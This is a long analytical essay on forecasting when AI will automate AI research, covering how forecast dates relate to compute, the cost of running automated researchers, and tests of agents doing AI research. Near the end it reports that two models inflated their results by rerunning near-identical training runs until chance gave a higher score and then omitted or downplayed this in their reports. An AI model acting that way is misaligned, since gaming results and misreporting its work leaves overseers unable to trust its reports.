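Kwa called his parameters educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the project. He could not usefully test the model on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. METR's later estimate for Anthropic provides a rough check. If training compute grows as before and AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, software has to improve about 2.1 times as fast. With middle values for *α*, that would take 35 times as much labour per remaining task, which would mean AI had automated 97% of research tasks by late 2026. Even with the highest *α* Kwa allows, the share would be 88%. He had put it at 50% or less in January. Either automation advanced far faster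 than his model predicts, labour matters more to research than he assumed, or, as Tadepalli argues, extra experiment compute produced much of the acceleration.

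## Forecasters who moved dates without giving a compute figure

Lifland and colleagues first estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then calculate a date. In most of the best-known reactions to o1 and o3, forecasters said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had come closer or moved further away without saying what this meant for compute. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though some of these forecasters had the automation of AI research in mind.

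### What a date leaves open

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, then

requirement = effective compute of the largest run today × (yearly growth)^(years until the date)

A forecast date gives only the number of years until automation. Suppose two forecasters at the start of 2025 both expect AI to automate AI research at the start of 2031, and both estimate that the largest existing training run used 10²⁶ FLOP.

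| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4-fold | 3-fold |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 12-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Largest run in 2031 (actual FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Implied requirement (effective FLOP) | 3 × 10³² | 8 × 10²⁹ |

The two requirements differ by a factor of about 360, and both sets of growth rates are defensible. A extends recent trends. B assumes training runs can't grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips for long, and that many algorithmic improvements stop helping in much larger models.

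If both forecasters then move their dates one year earlier because of o3, the change corresponds to a factor of 12 in compute for A and 4.5 for B. A reader can't tell from the new dates whether the forecasters lowered the compute requirement, rated existing models more highly, or came to expect faster growth.

How long the AI will think is another unknown. At GATE's default exchange rate, an AI that thinks 10,000 times longer than the minimum needs 100 times less training compute. If A expects the first automated researcher to think for that long, one that needs no extra thinking would require 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP of training compute, although A's forecast date is still 2031.

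### Kidd's "largely unchanged"

OpenAI announced o3's test results in December 2024, four months before it released the model. In January 2025 Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, judged that AGI timelines were "largely unchanged" but might be a year shorter.

Kidd's evidence was how forecasters on two sites had reacted. The Metaculus median had moved a year earlier, to mid-2031, and the Manifold estimate had moved from 2030 to 2029. But the Metaculus median had been moving between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so a one-year change was not unusual. Kidd suggested that forecasters might already have expected something like o3, since chains of thought were not new, and said he had no better estimate than theirs.

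Kidd also expected test-time compute to replace some training compute. He thought the first AGI would be a smaller model than it would have been without long reasoning, but would cost about 1,000 times more to run than people had expected. At GATE's rate, thinking 1,000 times longer substitutes for about 32 times more training compute. That would bring the date forward by 17 months if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or by 28 months if it grows 4.5-fold. Kidd's "a year closer" is therefore a little cautious by his own assumptions, though he didn't present it as a calculation.

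One commenter thought Kidd had missed the main use of a model like o1, which was to produce training data for its successor. When o1 solves a hard problem, the developer can cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on what remains. On this view, much of the compute o1 spends on answers should count as training compute for o3, and a forecaster who counts only the final training run will underestimate the total.

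### Todd's new driver

In spring 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* that AI progress was coming from larger pre-training runs, reasoning training, longer thinking, and better agents. He expected growth in compute and research staff to slow between about 2028 and 2032. He thought there was a roughly even chance that AI would be speeding up its own development by then, but said his estimate varied between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

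Todd gave more compute figures than most people who forecast dates, but he was estimating how much compute companies would have and did not say how much AGI would need. He expected effective compute to grow 12-fold a year, so that by about 2028 somebody would have trained a model with 300,000 times as much as GPT-4, or 6 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP if GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He expected AGI because of trends in test scores and METR's time horizons, which pointed to AI that could do projects of several weeks by the end of 2028.

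Todd called the 2028 model "GPT-6", and a commenter who objected to the name took it to imply more compute than Todd meant. The commenter assumed that each GPT generation uses 100 times more actual compute than the last, which puts GPT-6 at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and estimated that the training system would cost about $360 billion. Todd replied that he counted effective compute and expected the run to cost about $6 billion. If actual compute grows fourfold a year, his GPT-6 would use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the commenter's figure. The commenter also doubted that algorithmic gains of more than about 1.5-fold a year would continue through such a large increase in scale. If that is right, effective compute grows sixfold a year, and a run reaches Todd's level about two years later than he expected.

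Todd added reasoning training as a driver beside pre-training because companies could scale it up so much. He estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1 million on R1's reinforcement learning, and thought the leading companies could spend $1 billion. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000, which leaves even more room to scale. However, reasoning training on that scale is part of a company's total training compute, which Todd already counted as growing fourfold a year. He also expected a new driver like this every year or two. If so, reasoning training continues the 12-fold trend instead of adding to it.

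Todd also expected that in 2026 a buyer could pay 100,000 times more to get performance that would otherwise arrive in 2028. Two years of 12-fold annual growth add 2.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, so his estimate implies that about 2.3 orders of magnitude of test-time compute replace one of training compute. This is slightly less favourable than GATE's exchange rate of 2.

A year later Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expected something like AGI in three to four years if trends continued and in one to two if progress was accelerating. The main sign of acceleration was Claude Mythos, which represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal index. But Todd thought Anthropic might simply have increased training compute by an unusual amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was probably about five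 times larger. If so, Mythos arrived early because Anthropic did a larger training run sooner, which is no reason to think that AGI needs less compute.

### Greenblatt's two changes of mind

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought companies might make very fast progress on programming by scaling up reinforcement learning. After GPT-5 came out in August, he wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he now thought this less likely. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

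Greenblatt had thought that AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, though he could not rule out a one-time jump with o3 followed by a return to the older rate. He expected doublings every 170 days. At that pace, AI would succeed at 80% of month-long tasks in about four years. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require doublings every 96 days. Once AI could do month-long test tasks, he expected full automation of research engineering to take roughly two more years, and automating the rest of AI research to take between three months and a year and a half.

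GPT-5 probably did not use a much better pre-trained model than its predecessors. Greenblatt took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from additional reinforcement learning than from additional pre-training. If pre-training had become less productive, reaching a given ability that way would take more FLOP than older trends suggested. But Epoch AI thought OpenAI made this choice because it lacked the time and data to do more, which would delay AGI without changing how much compute it needs. OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, so any weakness in the returns to pre-training didn't last.

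In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to just under 30%. This slightly overstates the change, because the new figure is for a weaker milestone, at which a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. He gave about 26% for something close to full automation. His median for the weaker milestone was early 2031, compared with early 2030 for Ajeya Cotra's similar milestone.

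He had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, as long as it could easily test its own work. He estimated that the 50% time horizon on such projects was about 20 times METR's figure, whereas he had expected it to be four times. He also expected companies to increase training compute substantially in 2026, mostly for pre-training, and to gain a lot from it. Eight months earlier, weak returns to pre-training had been one of his reasons for caution.

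Greenblatt didn't estimate the training compute required in either forecast, but he suggested what might determine the requirement for full automation. AI still had poor judgement in many areas, including which research ideas to pursue. One explanation he offered is that judgement improves mainly through pre-training, except in areas where developers do a lot of reinforcement learning, and that pre-training progresses two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, reasoning training on mathematics does little to improve judgement, the hardest part of research.

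A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* accepted roughly the same probabilities as Greenblatt, but for different reasons. The commenter thought AI did well on huge software projects largely because they are easy to divide among many workers who each know little about the whole. If so, the compute needed to run many copies matters more, and further reinforcement learning matters less, than in Greenblatt's explanation.

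### Why expectations swung back and forth

80,000 Hours (2026) tried in January 2026 to explain why so many people had moved their dates twice in a year. In its account, people first moved their dates earlier because o1 and o3 could suddenly do so much that earlier models could not. The heads of AI companies added to the excitement, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said AGI was probably three to five years away. *AI 2027* then brought the idea of automated AI research to a much larger audience.

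The later pessimism had several causes, and they have different implications for compute.

| Reason for later dates | Implication for compute |
|---|---|
| Reasoning training improved mathematics and coding but not tasks such as booking a flight | Messy work needs more training, or different training, than people had hoped |
| More than two-thirds of the improvement came from longer thinking, and there are too few chips to repeat the increase | Ability grows more slowly and takes more compute to use |
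| Reinforcement learning teaches little for the compute it takes | Effective compute grows more slowly |
| AI research involves much more than software engineering | The requirement for automated research is higher than for automated coding |
| Improvements get harder to find | AI's help may only keep progress at its existing rate |

Only the first and fourth reasons concern the compute requirement. The second and third, which draw on Toby Ord's work, and the fifth concern how fast companies approach it. A forecaster who moved a date later for all five reasons would need further assumptions to say how much of the delay came from a higher requirement.

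The mood reversed while 80,000 Hours was preparing its account. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code became very popular over the winter, and in early February Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. In an update that month, 80,000 Hours said it did not know whether AI was improving faster or had become just good enough to be worth using widely, which can feel like an acceleration even if progress is steady. The second explanation would be a reason to expect more revenue, but not to change the estimated compute requirement.

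In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reports that by July he had moved his own dates about a year closer. In January he had said he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027. By July he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He cited the early arrival of useful agents, revenue growth, Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research, and the Mythos model. However, Anthropic's progress had apparently returned to its earlier rate in the two months after Mythos.

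Wiblin also withdrew much of his argument about longer thinking. Redwood Research had found that the cost of using AI on METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of the cost of hiring a person, even as the tasks grew longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people gave them bigger jobs. This removed a reason to expect a slowdown, but it is evidence about the cost of running models and doesn't change estimates of the compute needed to train them.

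### The Metaculus median

80,000 Hours measured the swing with a Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). It reported that the median forecast had moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. Metaculus' pages support the November 2033 figure fairly well, but they show that the median moved much more than this during the year.

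| Time of the estimate | Median |
|---|---|
| January 2025, as 80,000 Hours reports | July 2031 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2033 |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 |
| January 2026, as 80,000 Hours reports | November 2033 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 |

The July 2031 figure agrees with the "mid-2031" that Kidd gave in January. But the February copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gives 4 April 2030, so the median later moved back about three and a half years from its low point. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports a median of 2033 in July 2025. Most of the delay therefore came before GPT-5, so disappointment with that model can't explain most of it. The late-October figure comes from the page of a related question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be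 devised* (Anthony, 2020), and suggests that the median could move by several months in a couple of weeks.

By early December 2026, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had returned to 15 April 2030, almost exactly its February 2025 value. Over those 22 months, the time remaining fell from over five years to a little over three. If effective compute grew as expected in that period, the implied compute requirement is the same as before. If it grew faster, as the evidence from 2026 suggests, forecasters who kept the same date had in effect either raised the requirement or come to expect slower growth from then on.

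The 2025 delay, from July 2031 to November 2033, is even harder to convert into a compute requirement, because many people expect growth in compute to be slowing or to have slowed by then. At 12-fold growth a year, a 28-month delay corresponds to a 330-fold increase in the requirement. If compute and algorithms each improve by only 50% a year by then, the increase is less than sevenfold.

The question is also a poor guide to automated research because its definition of general AI includes robotic abilities. Forecasters may move their dates for reasons unrelated to compute requirements. Users have listed a collapse in funding, strong American regulation and a war over Taiwan among the factors that matter. In February 2025 the middle half of the forecasts ran from October 2026 to April 2038, a range more than three times as wide as the largest swing in the median.

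### Is a date enough?

A forecaster who gives a FLOP figure has to guess much of the compute behind reasoning models, which is a good reason to give only a date. A date can also reflect evidence that has no obvious value in FLOP, such as Greenblatt's experience of watching AI complete months of software work. In a March 2026 statement quoted by Wiblin, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, wrote that no strong quantitative indicators were left to show that transformative AI is not coming soon. He considered one to four years consistent with existing trends.

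Dated predictions are also easier to check. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt said he expected this to be clearly proven wrong by the middle of that year. Nobody can check Davidson's estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP this way, because a developer who succeeds with less compute may have found a better algorithm. Surveys can also show how people react to a particular model. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people over seven weeks. OpenAI announced o3 during that period, so the organisers could compare predictions made before and after the announcement.

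But a difference between dates can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores, but the two predictions need not go together. Eli Lifland had a median of around 2031, while Ege Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI sees how much each thinks test scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI as a crucial difference between them. Two people who differ in this way could agree about next year's models and the compute behind them, yet still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

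Forecasters also drew on one another's dates. Kidd took his from the forecasting sites, and Metaculus users list the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update among the factors behind their median. When several forecasts move together, the forecasters may all be responding to one piece of evidence, or to each other. 80,000 Hours thinks opinion overshot in both directions, and Greenblatt described his probabilities as unstable on reflection.

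When a forecaster gives only a date and later moves it, readers also can't tell which assumption was wrong. A reader of Todd's article complained that Dario Amodei had predicted something like AGI in two to three years and, 20 months later, was still predicting it in two to three years. Amodei could have underestimated the compute required, overestimated the growth of compute or algorithmic progress, or expected too much from a particular method. Cotra's forecast also missed, but she had stated each of its parts, so John Crox could correct her figure for algorithmic progress and keep the rest.

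## The compute needed to run automated researchers

Long reasoning can reduce the compute needed to train an automated researcher but increase the compute needed to run it. If it lets a smaller model do the work of a larger one, a company can build its first automated researcher sooner, but it can run fewer copies because each one uses more compute.

### Counting the copies

*Counting AGIs*, a post on LessWrong, gives the calculation in its simplest form:

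number of AI researchers = total running compute / compute per researcher

The answer depends on whose chips count. The total could cover the cluster that trained the system, all of one company's chips, or most of the chips in the world. The compute per researcher is

tasks per day × tokens per task × FLOP per token

Suppose a company sets aside 10²³ FLOP a day for running automated researchers, about what 12,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips deliver at 10% of their peak speed. Its model has 100 billion active parameters and uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If an automated researcher does 20 tasks a day and writes 100,000 tokens for each, it uses 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a day, and the company can run 250,000 of them. If reasoning multiplies the tokens per task by 30, it can run only about 8,300.

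The loss is temporary if the cost of a fixed ability keeps falling 5 to 10 times a year, the range found by Gundlach and colleagues. The time needed to get back to 250,000 is

years = log(30) / log(yearly fall in cost)

This gives a recovery time of 2.1 years for a fivefold annual fall and 1.5 years for a tenfold one. Epoch AI also gives a much wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance, and at the top of that range recovery takes six months. These figures assume constant spending. If a company also tripled its spending every year, recovery would take 1.3 years with the fivefold fall and 1 year with the tenfold one. But the calculation applies only to the first system's level of ability. If a company keeps moving to newer models that think even longer, its number of copies may not recover at all.

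### AI 2027's compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, made this kind of calculation for a whole company. It projected how the leading AI company would divide its chips, counted as the number of H100s with the same processing speed. Dean calls the division a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
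|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Total (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

The share of compute for running AI researchers stays at 6% through 2027, close to the 5% limit in the definition of an Automated Coder. Dean expected research labour to be abundant by then and compute for experiments to be scarce, so chips would be more useful for experiments than for running extra copies. The company would have about three H100-equivalents of experiment compute per copy in early 2027 and about nine by the end of the year.

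| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion |

Dean expected the models to shrink because automated research would find ways to fit the same ability into fewer parameters. Dean's summary gives a different figure for the end of 2027, about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed.

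The early figures look too high. Dean based them on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read stored data, because a model has to read its parameters and its record of the earlier text for every token it writes. The speed at which chips can do arithmetic also limits how many copies can run. In the first quarter, 300,000 copies would need about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The 400,000 H100-equivalents that Dean sets aside for them can do at most 4 × 10²⁰ at 16-bit precision, or about 1.6 × 10²¹ if they run four times as fast at 4-bit precision. Even at 4-bit precision, the copies would need 86% of the chips' peak speed, whereas Dean's estimate for OpenAI's service to customers in 2024 assumes 10%.

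The forecast is also based on tokens written rather than tasks finished. Dean estimates that an average of about 300,000 copies will run in 2027, each thinking 20 times as fast as a person, which is equivalent to 6 million people. If a task took 30 times as many tokens as this comparison assumes, the equivalent would be 200,000 people. That is still more than the tens of thousands who, according to Davidson, worked on the software of leading AI systems. In Dean's scenario, experiments would therefore remain the main constraint even if each task took much more thinking. The extra thinking would matter much more for a company with 12,000 spare chips than for one with 400,000.

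### Ord's case for fewer copies and a costlier start

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025) describes what heavy test-time compute would mean for the arrival of human-level AI. Ord revised the argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), a technical report for the research organisation GovAI.

He starts from the premise that training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which can run many copies of the model as soon as training ends. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had estimated millions of copies. If the model reaches its ability by thinking 100 times longer, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and the model's immediate effect on the world is smaller.

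The factor of 100 is too large if the alternative is an equally able model that thinks less, because that model would probably be bigger and use more compute per token. In February, Ord suggested this rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, thinking 100 times longer is equivalent to about 25 times as much pre-training. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, the larger model has five times as many and takes about five times the compute to run. On the same chips, the company would then run about 20 times fewer copies of the longer-thinking model than of the larger one. In October, Ord replaced the rule with a range, in which ten times as much inference is equivalent to 3 to 10 times as much pre-training.

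Ord also points out that a company could let each copy work more slowly instead of running fewer copies. Amodei had estimated that AI systems work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If they think for 100 times as long on each task, they would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. The company would get the same amount of work per day either way.

For research, however, the speed of each copy probably matters more than the number of copies. Tadepalli assumes that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. On that assumption, cutting the number of copies by a factor of 30 makes a team 5.5 times slower, but slowing each copy by the same factor makes the team 30 times slower. Running copies faster, though, greatly reduces how many can run on the same chips. In Dean's example, a thousand specialised chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies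 at 1,350 tokens per second. By the square-root rule, the smaller team would be only about 1.4 times as fast as the larger one, because its copies are 30 times faster but there are 440 times fewer of them.

Ord's other main argument is that the first human-level AI might cost more than human labour, because each tenfold increase in the amount of thinking a system does can make it up to ten times more expensive to run. If pre-training alone had produced the first human-level systems, they might have cost much less to run than the people they replaced, and their owners could have kept spending the profits on chips to run more copies. If the first systems are expensive instead, researchers could study them, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they changed the economy.

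The period in which automated researchers cost more than people could be short. Suppose a system that was expected to cost $10 a day needs 100 times as much thinking to do the work of a person paid $500 a day. It would cost $1,000 a day at first, but if costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it would reach $500 in about four or five months. The period may also not happen at all. Redwood Research found that AI's cost on METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of a person's even as the tasks got longer, which suggests that software work may not go through such a period. Research that needs many attempts and has no automatic test is more likely to go through one.

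### Thinking that a developer pays for once

These arguments assume the model does its extra thinking at deployment, on every task. A developer can instead have a model think for a long time while it writes training data, then train a new model to give equally good answers with less thinking. The extra thinking then counts as training compute and happens only once.

In the earlier example, suppose the company has its model solve 10 million problems with 3 million tokens of thinking each. This takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 60 days of the compute the company sets aside for running AI researchers. Training the model on solutions shortened to 100,000 tokens adds about a tenth as much compute. If the trained model does as well with 100,000 tokens as the original did with 3 million, the company can run 250,000 copies again after about two months, instead of waiting one and a half to two years for costs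 to fall.

Ord models this on AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go much as Jones's programs learned Hex. It used a neural network and a search that looked ahead before each move. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search chose, then repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network reached 3,055 without search, a professional-level rating.

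So training carried over much of what the search had found, but looking ahead still added more than 2,000 rating points. If language models behave the same way, the first automated researcher would still need some of its extra compute to run. Ord doesn't know whether repeating the process would work for language models. The gains could level off quickly, or each round could need a larger model, and he takes the lack of success by October 2025 as a reason for doubt. A single round is better established, since DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model.

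Thinking at deployment can reduce the compute needed to train a model but increase the compute needed to run it. Using thinking to produce training data has the opposite effects. Dean assumed that OpenAI used about 20% of its compute in 2024 to generate such data, 20 times as much as it used to run AI for its own researchers.

### Growth in the capacity to run agents

The supply of compute for running AI has grown quickly since Ord wrote. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Agents work through long texts in many steps, so they benefit more from fast memory and fast connections between chips than from extra arithmetic. Li therefore combined chip sales with an index, explained in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference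 performance* (2026), that accounts for memory and communication. Newer chips are much better at both.

If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, it takes 2.2 years to make up for a 30-fold increase in thinking. A forecaster who used the arithmetic figure would expect 3.6 years. Adding either period to the calculation based on falling costs would count better chips twice, because they also help lower costs. Epoch AI expects growth in capacity to slow.

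Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's as a whole. A company can therefore run more copies of an automated researcher by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but only until it has most of them.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on the chips made from 2025 to 2027. They projected how many chips manufacturers could make, given the supply of the fast memory each chip needs, and multiplied this by the number of agents one chip can run at once. The result was tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek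 V4 Pro, a model that takes less compute to run.

Full-time employees work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so Li and Bye's range corresponds to roughly 33 to 167 million top-tier agents. The choice of model therefore changes the count by a factor of 11 to 57, about as much as the 30-fold increase in thinking does in the earlier example. An agent here is only a continuously running session. The estimate doesn't cover how many tasks the agent finishes or whether it can do research, so it measures the top line of the copies calculation much better than the bottom one.

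Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. That rate cannot last long, because a company using 1% of its compute this way would reach 100% in less than seven months if its total stayed the same. Automated researchers will soon have to compete for chips with customers, training runs and their own experiments.

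### How much progress an agent buys

The number of copies matters only if the copies make progress. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring how much progress a given budget buys using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person improve something by the same amount. The agent achieves more than the person for the same spending below that budget, and less above it.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model judge the work behind each record. Both methods suggested that a 1% improvement takes around 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The expenditure horizon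 is then the budget *B* at which

agent's improvement in percent = *B* / $2,500

METR started six models from the March 2026 training record of just under 86 seconds and gave each a budget of about $10,000 for reasoning and experiments. It then reran their solutions many times to remove lucky results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, whereas $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster.

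The newer models' results kept improving as they spent more, but each doubling of the budget added only about as much as the one before. METR estimates that human progress in this contest has been roughly proportional to the hours worked. More computation therefore produced some research progress, but the return on additional spending soon fell below that of paying a person. The contest's maintainer thought much of the agents' work was fiddling with settings and would accept only 50% to 60% of the speed-up from the two best models.

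Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If the rest was thinking, then thinking 30 times longer would multiply the total cost by only 4 to 10. Without that extra thinking, a tenfold fall in the price of thinking would cut the total by only 9% to 27%. METR believes its agents wasted many experiments, so a better setup could change these shares. But it doubts that lower costs alone would change the size of the best improvement much.

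The dollar figures are rough. The horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% improvement takes a person $1,000 of work, and rises to $14,400 if it takes $10,000. METR also counted the cost of the agents' experiments but not the contestants', because it judged that contestants spent little on chips. A contest with quick, exact scores also suits agents better than most research does. Prime Intellect, which ran 153 autonomous attempts at a version of the same contest, is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would work in real model training.

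Better models may matter more than bigger budgets. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest in image recognition. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by adjusting the length of training, while Anthropic's later model Fable added new ideas to the best existing solution.

### Epoch AI's test of automated research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test that Epoch AI tried in October 2026. Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen.

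The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reasoning training uses a score for each attempt. This method also turns written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program, into a detailed training signal, without needing a stronger model as a teacher.

Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement over a strong existing one. But Sol's method made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

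Both models also used compute to make their results look better. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, even though they noted in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

This weakens the copies calculation, because somebody has to check the work. If checking takes people a tenth as long as doing the research themselves, AI can make them at most ten times as productive, whether the company runs 8,300 copies or 250,000.

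Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial copy, and Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble making a good idea work, in addition to a shortage of ideas.

An earlier study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found a similar weakness in agents given the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with about 100 hours left, while another agent stopped seven hours early even though its own reviewer had just rejected the paper. A larger allowance would probably not have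 helped the second agent, since it didn't use all the time it had.

Together these tests are good evidence that a company could not turn the models of mid-2026 into independent researchers by paying for more experiments on this scale, but they don't establish a limit. Epoch AI gave each model one budget, so its results don't show whether ten times as much would have raised Sol's 15% to 20% or to 60%. The test also covered a single invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. An estimate of the training requirement would have to settle whether the missing ability needs more pre-training, more reasoning training or a different kind of practice, and a failure at this budget doesn't show which.

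Tests of agents working alone also do not measure how much AI helps human researchers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours speeding up a training script with help from either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. So Fable 5 could save researchers much of their time even though it failed to invent a useful method on its own. But the pilot compared two models rather than two amounts of compute, so it does not show how much of the gain a company could have achieved by letting the older model think longer.
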